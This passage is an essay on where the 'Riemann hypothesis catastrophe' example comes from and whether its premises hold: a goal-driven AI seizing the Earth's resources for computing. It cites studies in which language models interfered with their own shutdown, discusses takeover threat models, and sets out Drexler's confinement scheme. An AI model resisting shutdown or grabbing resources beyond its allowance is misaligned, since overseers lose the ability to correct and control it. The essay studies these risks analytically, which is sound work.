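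Researchers can now test whether real machines resist shutdown, though the results are hard to interpret. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025), in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, gave AI models a series of simple problems and warned them partway through that the computer was about to shut down. Some models interfered with the shutdown mechanism to finish the problems, in up to 97% of trials in some cases, even when explicitly instructed not to. The rates varied a great deal with the model and the wording. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, argued that the models were probably trying to reconcile an instruction to finish the problems with an instruction to allow the shutdown. When they stated plainly that the shutdown took priority, the models they tested stopped interfering. This is good evidence that those models had no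 survival drive strong enough to override clear instructions. It is weaker evidence against goal pursuit, since a model that disables a shutdown because it thinks finishing comes first is also acting for the sake of its task. Schlatter and his colleagues also found that clearer instructions made a difference, but so did wording that evoked self-preservation, which is hard to explain if the models were only trying to finish the problems. Language models learn from human writing, in which people nearly always want to stay alive, so some of them may have come to resemble living things in a way that Butler's calm machines never did.

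## Where the Riemann hypothesis example comes from

The best-known version of the Riemann hypothesis example is a single sentence in *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a textbook by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. They write that Marvin Minsky once suggested that a program designed to solve the hypothesis might take over "all the resources of Earth" to build more powerful supercomputers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with dangers from AI, quotes the passage in *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI* (2013) and notes that 1,200 universities use the book.

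Russell and Norvig do not say when or where Minsky made the suggestion. The earliest known dated text with the example is from 2001 and presents it without mentioning Minsky. The closest remark traced to Minsky is about chess, and it was published in 2015 as another man's recollection of a conversation.

### Minsky's afterword to *True Names*

Minsky did publish a warning about intelligent machines, in an afterword to Vernor Vinge's story *True Names*. He wrote it in 1983, according to Muehlhauser's *Minsky on AI risk in the 80s and 90s*, and it came out in 1984.

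Minsky (1984), in *"Society of Mind" version of epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel, "True Names"*, notes that people constantly use things they don't understand. If an architect invented a strange new device that did the job of a door, he could put a knob and an EXIT sign on it and every visitor would know what to do. Minsky expected that people would similarly program computers by expressing their intentions through gestures and examples, and "intention-understanding programs" would write the code. He thought this convenience would bring three risks.

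One risk is that people will let a servant, whether a program or not, choose how to achieve their goals. The more methods the servant can choose from, the greater the risk of accidents, and people may find out too late that it misinterpreted their goals, "perhaps even maliciously". His examples are Faust, the Sorcerer's Apprentice and "The Monkey's Paw".

Wiener had used the last two stories for much the same purpose. Minsky adds the point about the range of methods, which helps explain the Riemann hypothesis example. A program that can only rearrange formulas in its own memory can't do much damage while looking for a proof, but one that is free to use any means could use the planet's resources. Minsky warns that a servant may choose badly, but he doesn't suggest that it would tend to choose more computers.

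Minsky calls the next risk self-deception. People like to say that they know what they want but can't express it clearly enough. Minsky thinks this assumes an inner self with unmixed wishes, and that nobody has one. This goes further than Wiener, who wrote as if people had a purpose they really desired and the difficulty lay in getting it into the machine. If Minsky is right, even a program that understood its owner perfectly might find no single intention to carry out. The Riemann hypothesis example avoids this problem because mathematicians know exactly what the hypothesis states.

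Minsky wrote that the "ultimate risk" comes when people design goal-achieving programs that make themselves more and more powerful. He expected people to be tempted to do this, partly for the power and partly to avoid having to work out what they want. He thought anyone offered three wishes by a genie would first ask what to wish for. If machines were this powerful, he warned, the slightest careless accident of design could make them "place their goals ahead of ours".

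He illustrates this with machines from fiction. Jack Williamson's robots protect people from themselves, and the computer in D. F. Jones's *Colossus* decides on its own to save people from an enemy they hadn't suspected. HAL decides that people cannot properly appreciate the mission they gave it. The Mailman, the villain of *True Names*, has its own motives.

These machines override people for different reasons, and Minsky does not look for a common one. His self-improving programs grow more powerful because their designers programmed them to, whereas in the later argument a machine would have reason to seek power even if its designers had told it only to prove a theorem. The afterword contains part 1, a machine that pursues a goal its owners didn't intend, and part 3, a machine that grows more capable. Minsky doesn't discuss machines acquiring resources or mention the Riemann hypothesis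 there.

A longer version on the web, Minsky's *Afterword to Vernor Vinge's novel, True Names*, has the same date as his file, 1 October 1984, but also a note that the text was "considerably revised", so we can't use the date to determine when he wrote any particular sentence. Most of the changes to his account of the three risks are small. Minsky adds to the second risk that "our goals themselves are ambiguous", and the Mailman now "evolves" its ambitions. He still describes all three risks without mentioning resources or the Riemann hypothesis.

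One passage in the revised version comes closer to the later argument. Minsky writes that people like to think they seek knowledge for its own sake, but that they use it to gain "whichever ends we seek", and may decide that they first need "yet more and more knowledge". Knowledge here is an instrumental goal that serves many ends, much as health did in Hume's two chains of reasons. But Minsky is describing the human mind and doesn't apply the idea to machines.

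### Yudkowsky names the catastrophe

By the late 1990s, members of the Extropians mailing list, an email group for enthusiasts of future technology, were discussing machines that would use people as raw material. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) told the list that he was still sure superintelligent machines would be ethical, but no longer sure that this ruled out their "taking us apart for spare atoms". He wrote that the machines could erase people who posed no threat to them, because "simple efficiency may require it".

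This worry is about resources and doesn't depend on the machines being hostile. But Yudkowsky was imagining machines that might be right to destroy people, which is different from machines that destroy people to finish a piece of mathematics. The message contains no theorem and does not mention Minsky.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a researcher at the Singularity Institute (later MIRI), published *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001. By a Friendly AI he meant, roughly, one whose goals include the good of human beings. On page 91 he describes "The Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe", in which a person asks an AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis. The AI turns all the matter in the solar system into "computronium" (matter arranged for computing) and exterminates humanity in the process.

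He classes this as a "subgoal stomp", in which a machine pursues a subgoal in a way that ruins the final goal the subgoal was supposed to serve. He compares it to putting on shoes before socks, and describes two ways it could happen.

In one, the machine's final goal is to fulfill people's requests, and it works on the hypothesis only because somebody asked it to. Converting the solar system would then defeat the machine's purpose, since it would probably kill the person who wanted the proof. The machine might do it anyway if it failed to think far enough ahead or didn't know that people would object. Yudkowsky considered this unlikely. He argued that a machine clever enough to rebuild the solar system would also notice that destroying it was unfriendly, and that even a crude check on how many grams of matter a plan would affect could alert the machine to plans that needed more thought. If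 machines were prone to such mistakes, he expected researchers to see plenty of harmless ones in the laboratory first.

The other way is to make solving the Riemann hypothesis the machine's final goal, perhaps its only one. Yudkowsky thought this would take "sheer gibbering stupidity". The person who asks for a solution wants it for some further reason. There has to be someone to report the answer to, and nobody wants it badly enough to kill six billion people. A machine given the request without the reasons behind it cannot weigh the answer against anything else.

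Only this second machine fits the later argument. Greater intelligence would help the first machine avoid the mistake, because it cares about the people who made the request. The second machine makes no mistake by its own standard, so greater intelligence would only make it better at converting the solar system. Its goal is misspecified because somebody made one of their own instrumental goals the machine's final goal.

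Yudkowsky used the example to argue against people who hoped to control an AI by giving it narrow orders, which he thought more dangerous than giving it the reasons behind those orders. He was not predicting that an ordinary theorem-proving program would destroy everybody. He comes closer to Bostrom's thesis in a separate passage on page 94, where he writes that certain subgoals are "convergent across multiple possible supergoals" ("supergoal" is his word for a final goal).

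Yudkowsky doesn't credit anyone with the example when he tells it, or claim to have invented it. He introduces it as a variant of one of the "most frequently asked" failures, so people had probably put similar cases to him before. The text is good evidence that the example existed by 2001 and that he was using the name by then, but much weaker evidence that he thought of the example himself.

### Russell and Norvig credit Minsky

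The textbook sentence as people now quote it must come from the third edition, which has a copyright date of 2010, or a later one, though people who quote it sometimes date it to the second edition, of 2003. In the extract that MIRI printed, the sentence begins with "Similarly" because it follows one about Omohundro, whom Russell and Norvig cite with the date 2008, and his warning about an innocuous chess program. They discuss a 2008 paper by Yudkowsky in the paragraph before. A forum post, *AGI and Friendly AI in the dominant AI textbook*, quotes another passage from the book in which they cite the same two papers and promise to return to the subject in chapter 26. The third edition was current when MIRI published its extract in 2013.

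Russell and Norvig already list the end of the human race among six possible effects of AI in the corresponding chapter of the second edition (2003), *Philosophical Foundations*. In the third edition's list, they replaced the loss of privacy with the use of AI "toward undesirable ends". They may have mentioned Minsky in the second edition in different wording, so the third is the earliest that can be shown to credit him.

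Russell and Norvig give no source for crediting the idea to Minsky. They give dates for Good's 1965 paper and the two 2008 papers, but they write only that Minsky "once suggested" the idea. Academics often use such a phrase for something they heard at a lecture or over dinner. Russell and Norvig were well placed to hear the suggestion from Minsky or from colleagues, but they don't claim to have been present when he made it.

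They knew Yudkowsky's later work, so they might also have read his version and attached the wrong name to it. But his version has the solar system, computronium and the extermination of humanity, while their sentence has the Earth and supercomputers and doesn't mention anybody dying. These differences suggest only weakly that they got the story elsewhere, because anyone writing for students might replace "computronium" with a more familiar word.

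They conclude from the two examples that even a program meant only to "play chess or prove theorems" needs safeguards if it can learn and alter itself. They seem to have added the condition about learning themselves, since the program in the sentence about Minsky needs only a goal and some way of taking over resources.

### Drexler remembers a conversation about chess

Eric Drexler, the nanotechnology writer whose plan for confining machines Vinge criticised in 1993, did his doctorate at MIT, where Minsky chaired his committee. Drexler's *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (2015) proposed ways to get solutions from superintelligent systems without turning them into agents with plans of their own. On the second page, he explains where his concerns came from and recalls a conversation with Minsky around 1990.

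As Drexler remembers it, Minsky was talking about hierarchies of goals. He said that for an infant, the high-level task of learning language is a subgoal of getting a drink of water, and then that for a machine trying to play perfect chess, turning the universe's resources into computers is a "potential subgoal".

A thirsty child who can ask for water is more likely to get it, so wanting a drink can give the child a reason to learn a language, even though learning a language seems much more important. On the most natural reading, Minsky means that the size of a task doesn't determine its place among an agent's goals, so an agent could use even the universe as a means to playing a game of chess.

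Minsky's remark contains part 4 of the later argument, the acquisition of resources as a means to a goal. Drexler records no reason from Minsky, but the word "subgoal" makes it fairly clear that the machine would use more computers to examine more positions. The remark doesn't include part 5, since the chess machine doesn't resist anybody. It also doesn't mention what would happen to people, who would presumably be among the universe's resources.

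Muehlhauser reads more into it, writing that by 1990 Minsky was making the "now-standard" argument that resource acquisition dangerous to humans is a natural subgoal of almost any final goal. Drexler remembers only a "potential" subgoal of one machine. The infant example makes it likely that Minsky had a general point about subgoals in mind. But the infant and the machine have different goals that lead to different subgoals, a language and computers, so they don't show that almost any goal would lead to the same one.

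### How the wording varies

The published versions differ in what they have the machine do and in how much it takes.

| Version | Machine's task | What it takes | What it builds | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2001 | Solve the Riemann hypothesis | All matter in the solar system | Computronium | Exterminated |
| Russell and Norvig, third edition | Solve the Riemann hypothesis | All the resources of Earth | Supercomputers | Not mentioned |
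| Bostrom, 2014 | Evaluate the Riemann hypothesis | The Solar System | Computronium | Used as material |
| Drexler, 2015, recalling about 1990 | Play perfect chess | The resources of the universe | Computers | Not mentioned |

Bostrom's version, in *Superintelligence*, almost certainly descends from Yudkowsky's, directly or through other writers. Both are called the Riemann hypothesis catastrophe, and in both the machine turns the Solar System into computronium. Bostrom's machine also uses the atoms of whoever once cared about the answer, and Yudkowsky had remarked that the catastrophe would probably destroy the person who wanted the proof. It is very unlikely that two people would independently choose the same name, the Solar System and computronium.

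An entry in the wiki of the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research site, links Yudkowsky's story to Minsky. Its editors describe an AI that turns the solar system into computronium, cite page 91 of *Creating Friendly AI*, and add, without giving a source, that the idea "possibly originates" with Minsky in a slightly different phrasing. A reader could easily conclude that Minsky told a story about computronium, but nobody reports that he did.

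The same editors also changed the task. According to the edit history on LessWrong, a related site, the AI at first had to "solve" the hypothesis, and an editor changed this to "prove". If the hypothesis is false, a machine that has to prove it can never succeed, whereas one that has to evaluate it can finish by finding a counterexample. "Solve" could mean either, so the edit could turn a task that can be finished into one that can't, which affects how long the machine would have a reason to gather resources. The change looks like a correction of style, since mathematicians speak of proving a hypothesis.

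Other retellings are even looser. In a 2014 MetaFilter discussion, *Artificial Intelligence as an existential threat*, one commenter quoted a version in which a machine with the goal of solving the Riemann hypothesis might convert "all available mass" to computronium.

Drexler's version shares no distinctive wording with the other versions. His machine plays chess, takes the whole universe and builds ordinary computers. If Drexler had picked up the textbook's credit to Minsky and mistaken it for a memory of his own, the machine would more likely have been working on the Riemann hypothesis.

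### Weighing the recollection against the dated text

Anyone can check what Yudkowsky wrote in 2001, but his text doesn't show that nobody told the story earlier. Drexler's recollection places it about eleven years earlier, but relies on his memory of one conversation, which he dates only approximately.

Drexler was recalling the remark after twenty-five years, and work published in that time could have altered his memory of it. Omohundro made the chess machine a familiar example in 2007 and 2008. Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, and Drexler's report, published by the Oxford institute that Bostrom directed, takes that book as its starting point. Drexler could have remembered a vaguer remark about computers and chess and made it more specific without noticing. His phrase "potential subgoal" is one that a reader of Bostrom would expect.

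Several things support Drexler's account, however. He was in the conversation himself, and nobody else who tells a version of the story claims to have been. AI researchers already used the word "subgoal", so it needn't have come from Bostrom. His account of discussing untrustworthy AI systems with Minsky in about 1990 also fits his known interests, since Vinge was arguing against Drexler's confinement plan by 1993. Drexler mentions the remark in a note about the history of his own ideas, and wasn't trying to establish that Minsky came first. In the same note he admits that Minsky suggested he write his ideas up and that "procrastination ensued".

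The remark about a thirsty baby is probably the best evidence that Drexler's memory is accurate. It plays no part in the later debate about AI, so he is unlikely to have picked it up there, and a false memory would be more likely to contain the famous part of the argument. The remark also fits the passage in the revised afterword where Minsky treats knowledge as a means to whatever people want, including built-in needs such as nutrition.

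The textbook gives some independent support. Russell and Norvig disagree with Drexler about the machine's task, but they all name the same man and describe a machine with a purely intellectual task that takes vast resources to build computers. One account could have influenced the other, since the textbook was in print years before Drexler's report, and Drexler could have told the story to colleagues even earlier. Still, the disagreement about the task makes simple copying less likely.

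Minsky therefore probably made some such remark in conversation by about 1990. It is much less certain that he ever mentioned the Riemann hypothesis. He may have used chess on one occasion and the hypothesis on another. Or he may have talked only about chess, and someone who retold the story may have changed the task. Russell and Norvig put Omohundro's chess program and Minsky's theorem-prover in consecutive sentences, and examples that similar are easy to mix up.

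No text by Minsky containing the Riemann hypothesis example has surfaced. Muehlhauser was collecting Minsky's early statements about AI risk, and his post quotes the afterword and Drexler's recollection but no version with the Riemann hypothesis. He had been executive director of MIRI, which reprinted the textbook's sentence, and would surely have used a version in Minsky's own words if he had known of one.

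There could still be one. Minsky wrote books and gave many interviews and talks, and an earlier version by somebody else could have gone unnoticed in the large Extropians archive from 1996 to 2000. Minsky's talks may be a better place to look than his books. In 1985 he gave an after-dinner speech at the Personal Computer Forum, and a newsletter published by Esther Dyson printed a transcript. The blogger ^z (2024) writes in *MarvinMinskySpeaks* that much of the speech had appeared in a different form as the afterword to *True Names*. Minsky evidently reworked his material in talks, so a version with the Riemann hypothesis could have reached Russell and Norvig without his ever publishing it.

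## Whether a theorem-proving machine would need the Earth's resources

Whoever told the story first, it assumes that a machine trying to settle the Riemann hypothesis could make use of a planet full of computers. For most of the story's life nobody knew what a proof would take. Then, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude, the company's AI system. He released it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified that the proof was correct. (Mathlib is a large library of mathematics written in Lean.)

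Settling the hypothesis therefore did not require the Earth's resources. But the machine in the story has to decide, before it has a proof, how many computers to gather. If extra computers improve its chances and have no downside for it, it has a reason to take far more than it will turn out to need.

### What the hypothesis claims

There are 78,498 prime numbers below one million. They are spaced irregularly, but a smooth formula, the logarithmic integral, estimates fairly well how many there are up to any point. For one million it gives about 78,628, which is 130 too many.

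In 1859 the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann connected the size of such errors with the zeta function. For any number *s* greater than 1, this function is the sum

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians have a standard way to extend the function to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part and can be plotted as points on a plane. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, for reasons that are easy to explain. It also has infinitely many other zeros, and one of the first is near ½ + 14.13*i*. Riemann's hypothesis is that all of these other zeros have a real part of exactly ½, so they lie on a single vertical line. If they do, the error in the prime count stays small, and is at most about 550 at one million. A zero off the line would mean much bigger errors at some higher numbers.

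The hypothesis suits the example because a single zero off the line would refute it, but no finite amount of checking can prove it. Platt and Trudgian (2020), in *The Riemann hypothesis is true up to 3·10^12*, checked the lowest 12,363,153,437,138 zeros, up to a height (imaginary part) of 3,000,175,332,800. They used interval arithmetic, which keeps an upper and a lower bound for every number instead of one rounded value. This matters over trillions of zeros, and they complained that it was unclear how some earlier calculations had stopped rounding errors from building up.

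Number theorists have good reason to distrust even twelve trillion successes as evidence. The logarithmic integral overestimates the number of primes up to one million, and up to every other point where anyone has made the comparison. Yet J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that it sometimes gives too few. The first known case is near 10³¹⁶, far too high for anyone to count the primes.

Until November 2026 the search for a proof had no known end either. A machine could look for a proof and for a zero that would disprove the hypothesis at the same time, and it would eventually finish unless the hypothesis was true but impossible to prove from the machine's axioms. Nobody could rule that out, because Kurt Gödel had shown in 1931 that any reasonable set of axioms leaves some truths about numbers unprovable. Even partway through the search, nobody could have known how much longer it would take or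 whether it would end.

### From a proof to a planet

Russell and Norvig tell the story in one sentence. Getting from "settle the hypothesis" to "take the Earth" requires at least six premises, most of which they don't state.

| Premise | In Russell and Norvig's sentence |
|---|---|
| The machine's goal is to settle the hypothesis | Stated |
| More computing improves its chances | Implied, as the reason for the supercomputers |
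| No amount of computing is ever enough | Left out |
| The machine cares about nothing else, including people | Left out |
| Taking more costs the machine nothing that matters to its goal | Left out |
| The machine can reach beyond the computers people gave it and get past anyone who objects | Left out |

The least obvious of these premises is that no amount of resources is ever enough. Answering one yes-or-no question seems like a task with an end, unlike making bottles or winning as many chess games as possible. Under this premise, the task is open-ended, at least until the machine has its answer.

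Rebuilding the Earth as computers would take time that the machine could have spent on mathematics, and, as with the machine translating an encyclopedia, losing a fight with people could stop it from reaching its goal. The premise about these drawbacks is easy to overlook because a planet seems like pure gain for a machine that could use more computers.

Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, doubts that the machine could reach beyond those computers. Without human cooperation, he writes, a power-seeking AI would remain "an impotent brain in a vat", because people would have to build its processors and supply its power. Good's machine of 1970 also needed cooperation, and got it by recommending its own operators. Pinker is right that the machine would need people at first, but it doesn't follow that they would refuse to help.

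The 2026 proof bears on ability more than on any other premise. Yudkowsky, quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, called the hypothesis the one mathematical result that people had named in advance as the "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". He argued that the methods behind the proof should work for anything one can test, including improving AI. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* allows that he may be right, but suggests that such skill may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming, so an AI could solve the hardest problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. In 2001, Yudkowsky had used the example differently, to warn about what a machine might do if a proof was its only goal. In 2026 he treated the proof as a measure of how capable machines had become, and a machine can be capable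 of proving the theorem without aiming to take over anyone's computers.

### How much computing is enough

A simple model separates the value of more computing from its cost. Suppose that a machine with *C* units of computing finds a proof with probability

*P*(*C*) = 1 − exp(−*C*/*C*₀).

The constant *C*₀ measures how hard the problem is. With *C*₀ units of computing, the machine has a 63% chance of success, and each further *C*₀ units remove 63% of the remaining chance of failure. The chance of success keeps rising but never reaches 100%, so if computing is free, the machine has a reason to take every computer it can get.

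Now let each unit cost *k*, measured on the same scale as the chance of a proof. The machine then tries to make

1 − exp(−*C*/*C*₀) − *kC*

as large as possible. It should go on adding computing until the next small amount raises the chance of a proof by no more than it costs. Setting the two equal gives

(1/*C*₀) × exp(−*C*/*C*₀) = *k*, and therefore *C* = *C*₀ ln(1/(*kC*₀)),

provided that *kC*₀ is less than 1. For *C*₀ = 1 and *k* = 0.01, the best amount is about 4.6 units.

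| Units of computing | Chance of a proof | Chance minus cost, for *k* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.2% | 0.622 |
| 2 | 86.5% | 0.845 |
| 4.6 | 99.0% | 0.944 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.900 |
| 20 | 99.9999998% | 0.800 |

The chance of a proof rises all the way down the table, but beyond 4.6 units the gain is smaller than the penalty for using more. Even a very small penalty keeps the best amount low. If *k* were a million times smaller, the best amount would rise only from 4.6 units to 18.4.

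For a very hard problem, let *C*₀ be 200 and keep *k* at 0.01. The first unit would then raise the chance of a proof by only about half a percentage point, but its penalty would equal a full point, so the machine should not start. With this *k*, the machine would never choose to use more than about 37 units (1/*k* divided by *e*, the base of natural logarithms), however hard the problem. A machine penalized for computing would therefore give up on the problems that might require a planet's resources.

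This is reassuring only if somebody has written the right penalty for using resources into the machine's goal. A penalty based on the machine's electricity bill would discourage it from running computers it has to pay for, but not from running stolen ones on somebody else's bill. The penalty would have to include whatever other people lose when the machine takes something, which is much harder to write down.

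In the model, the machine also chooses its whole supply in advance. If it instead acquired resources as it needed them and stopped as soon as it had a proof, it would use one unit on average when *C*₀ is 1. But if it had used 4.6 units without success, its chances with the next unit would be the same as at the start, so it would never have a reason to give up. A real researcher learns from failure, and a machine that had tried every method it knew ought to suspect that the problem was harder than it had thought.

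The model also leaves out time and the chance that no proof exists. A machine that needed a proof quickly would benefit from many computers at once, even if a few would eventually find one. Allowing for the chance that no proof exists would make the curve level off somewhere below 1. What the machine stands to lose by seizing computers also doesn't rise steadily with the number seized, as *k* does, because a single theft that alarms people may lead to the machine losing everything it has.

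Nobody knows *C*₀ beforehand. About five weeks before the proof appeared, the mathematician Terence Tao thought that the hypothesis needed something beyond current AI and might be proved around 2050. The figure is uncertain even in hindsight. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* reports that Alpöge and Claude worked on the proof for about six weeks, but Grey Enlightenment's blog post *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) says that Alpöge has not disclosed how much of Anthropic's computing they used. Even that amount would not settle *C*₀, because they may have been lucky. A machine that was as unsure as Tao, and gave no weight to how much computing it used, would have had good reason to gather a lot of it.

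### A finite task can call for a planet too

Chess, the game in Minsky's remark to Drexler, has no such uncertainty about whether an answer exists. The number of positions is finite, so a machine could in principle list them all, work backwards from the checkmates, and record whether each is a win, a draw or a loss. With the complete table, it would never make a mistake and would have no more positions to examine.

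A common estimate puts the number of legal positions at about 5 × 10⁴⁴. The Earth contains about 10⁵⁰ atoms, or roughly 200,000 for each position. If the machine could store one position's result in 100 atoms, it would need

5 × 10⁴⁴ × 100 = 5 × 10⁴⁶ atoms,

which is 0.05% of the Earth. That sounds modest, but it comes to about 3 × 10²¹ kilograms, or twice the mass of the oceans. If each result took 200,000 atoms, the table would use up the whole planet.

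A computer that processed 10¹⁸ positions a second would take about 1.6 × 10¹⁹ years to finish, more than a billion times the present age of the universe. To finish within a century, the machine would need about 160 million billion such computers.

A finite task can therefore still be enormous, so giving a machine a finite task does not guarantee that it is safe. The calculation assumes that the machine has to examine every position, but it may not have to. Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, but researchers solved the game in 2007 with only about 10¹⁴ calculations, because they could show that most positions did not affect the result. Nobody knows whether the work needed to solve chess can be reduced enough to make it feasible.

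### Better methods instead of more computers

The checkers result suggests an objection to the whole example. A clever machine might look for a better method and leave the planet alone.

For proofs the objection is very strong. Imagine a crude machine that writes out every possible text in an alphabet of 50 symbols, starting with the shortest, and checks whether each one is a proof. Every extra symbol multiplies the number of texts by 50. Suppose the machine replaces its one computer with 10⁵⁰ of them, one for every atom in the Earth. In the same time it can now search texts that are longer by

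50 ÷ log₁₀ 50 ≈ 29 symbols,

which is less than half a line of print. The Earth would be almost worthless to this machine.

The actual history supports the same conclusion. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that an employee who was not a mathematician had told an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. Claude did not find a proof, but it showed that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie on the line. Mathematicians had previously proved this for only 41.6%. Claude mainly combined results that several mathematicians had already published, including a paper from 2000. Alpöge likewise described starting from two quite different ideas that he had seen work together in a much simpler setting.

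His proof was still 17 million lines long, but the theorem can be proved in far fewer. Rubinstein (2026) records in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that a group at Anthropic had used Claude to rewrite it in about 76,000 lines by 25 November, five days after its release. The rewritten proof was less than half of one per cent of the original length.

Better methods still require computing, both to find them and to write out the details. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, but translating his proof into Lean took Claude nearly two weeks and, by Anthropic's count, about six billion tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one). The two August sessions on the Riemann hypothesis had produced 31 million tokens.

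A better method, which lowers *C*₀ in the model, also makes each computer more valuable. Improving the method can therefore increase the best amount of computing before further improvements reduce it. With *k* at 0.01, a machine does not attempt a problem with *C*₀ = 200. If it finds a method ten times as good, *C*₀ falls to 20 and the best amount of computing rises from zero to 32 units. If the method then improves another two-hundredfold, *C*₀ falls to 0.1 and the best amount falls to 0.7 units.

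A theorem-proving machine with an excellent method might succeed without the Earth's resources. Extra computers would still be of some value to it, though perhaps very little, and if nothing in its goal counts against using them, it still has a reason to take more.

### Doubt about a finished proof

The usual argument is that a machine whose goal is to settle a question might keep working even after it has the answer, because it can never be completely sure the answer is right. Bostrom made this point in *Superintelligence* about a machine told to make exactly one million paperclips, which could go on counting them forever in case it had made a mistake.

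The Riemann proof shows how small the remaining doubt can get. Buggy or malicious code in the proof could have made the checking software accept it wrongly, and a long enough argument might have proved something slightly different from the hypothesis. The Lean and Mathlib communities addressed the first risk by checking an export of the proof that could not execute any code, and the second by using two independent tools to compare what Alpöge had proved with Mathlib's existing statement of the hypothesis. Several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the proof.

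When Rubinstein tested the shortened version, six checkers approved it. Suppose that each had one chance in a thousand of missing a flaw, and that their mistakes were independent. The chance that all six would miss it is then

(1/1,000)⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸,

or one in a billion billion. The true figure is probably larger, since programs that do the same job may well share a mistake. Understanding AI puts the remaining possibility in these terms: the proof can be wrong only if all the programs have unnoticed bugs at once.

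More checking would lower the figure, but not to zero. Two of the programs come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false argument, but those proofs rely on set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. Gödel showed that set theory can't prove its own consistency if it is consistent. A machine whose only goal was certainty could therefore always find another possible source of error.

People handle this by deciding when to stop. The Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" after a day. According to Techno-Science, the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a proof, requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians, but not certainty.

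The reply is correct as far as it goes, but I don't think it is a strong argument. If the remaining doubt is 10⁻¹⁸, further checking can improve the machine's position by no more than that, and even a small risk would outweigh the gain. A war with humanity might destroy every copy of the proof, and even if the chance of this were only one in a billion, it would be a billion times larger than the doubt the machine hoped to remove. A machine with a well-checked proof would therefore have reason to take the Earth only if it could do so with practically no risk to the proof. A machine still looking for a proof could have reason to do so without that assumption, because extra computers might make a real difference to its chances of finding one.

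Designers could also give the machine a stopping rule like the Clay Institute's, by making its goal a proof that passes six named checkers and giving no credit for confidence beyond that. The machine might still assign some probability to the checkers not having run. But it would have a reason to continue only if its own records might be wrong, and the possible gain would again be tiny.

### Knowing what people meant

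Pinker calls stories like this one "self-refuting". He says they require an AI brilliant enough to transmute elements and rewire brains, yet so "imbecilic" that it causes havoc through basic misunderstandings. In his view, working out what a speaker means in context is part of intelligence, so nobody could build an intelligent machine and forget to include it.

Pinker is probably right that such a machine would understand the request. A system that could rebuild the Earth would surely realise that the mathematicians wanted to survive and read the proof. But the example doesn't depend on a misunderstanding, and neither did the one about the machine told to make people smile. Pinker's own remark that "being smart is not the same as wanting something" applies here too, because a machine can understand people without wanting to please them.

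Pinker argues that intelligence includes choosing the action that best satisfies conflicting goals, so a machine that pursued one aim at the expense of everything else would not be intelligent. But goals can conflict only if the machine has more than one. If a theorem-prover doesn't value human life, it has no reason to weigh human life against finding the proof, however intelligent it is.

Yudkowsky's position in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) was closer to Pinker's than one might expect. Early in the text, he imagined a sceptic using the Riemann hypothesis story against anyone who tries to define good behavior in a paragraph. He replied that the story is disturbing because everyone in the audience, including the sceptic, can see that the machine has behaved badly. He thought that if engineers could build an AI with the same full understanding, they might not need to compromise on its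 design. But he wanted that understanding to guide the AI's choices. He saw no improvement in an AI that used it only to predict what people would say while it went on collecting computers.

Pinker also objects that the story requires engineers who can design an all-powerful AI but would give it control of the universe without first testing how it works. This seems to me a better objection, since it challenges the premise that anyone would build a machine that cares about nothing but a theorem. Yudkowsky agreed that building one would be extremely stupid. But testing is less of a safeguard than Pinker suggests, since a machine like the weak translating machine may behave well in the laboratory only because it would probably fail if it resisted.

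The real proof is also a harmless case of people getting the answer they asked for but not everything they wanted. Tao has said that mathematicians prize the hypothesis partly because they expected a proof to require a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between old ones. They got a file that no human could read through. According to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, Claude's explanation in ordinary language ran to more than a quarter of a million pages, and Alpöge decided not to publish it. Kevin Buzzard, one of the mathematicians who verified the result, said that they knew the proof was correct but didn't know what it was.

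There was no misunderstanding in this case. Alpöge wanted an explanation too, and others have started to write one. But the goal "settle the hypothesis" leaves out most of the reason for wanting it settled, and a machine with only that goal would fully achieve it by producing the unreadable file.

### Keeping the machine to its allowance

Engineers might avoid the problem by building a solver that works only with the computers they assign to it. Drexler's 2015 report, the source of the chess story, is largely about how to do this. He compares two ways superintelligent systems might develop. In the dangerous one, a system learns about the world in general, forms long-range goals, and makes and carries out global plans. In the safer one, a system explores solutions to a problem people set, computes "using assigned resources", and finishes by delivering an answer.

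He proposes that engineers get this result by controlling what the machine knows and what it can carry over from one job to the next, rather than by telling it to behave.

1. They start with a learning system that has as little built-in knowledge as possible.
2. They teach it one subject, and leave out things like politics and geography that it could use to make plans about the world.
3. They select versions that solve problems in that subject with few resources, which leaves less room for the system to do anything else.
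4. They let it receive problems and return answers only in the language of the subject, such as mathematical expressions.
5. They restart it from a saved copy between problems, so that it needn't carry anything forward.

Theorem-proving suits this plan unusually well, and Drexler lists superintelligent theorem provers among his examples. A mathematician can state the Riemann hypothesis without mentioning the Earth, people or the price of computers. A machine that has never learned that the Earth exists can hardly plan to use its resources. The answer is also safer to accept than most, because a separate program can check the proof, so nobody has to trust the machine that found it.

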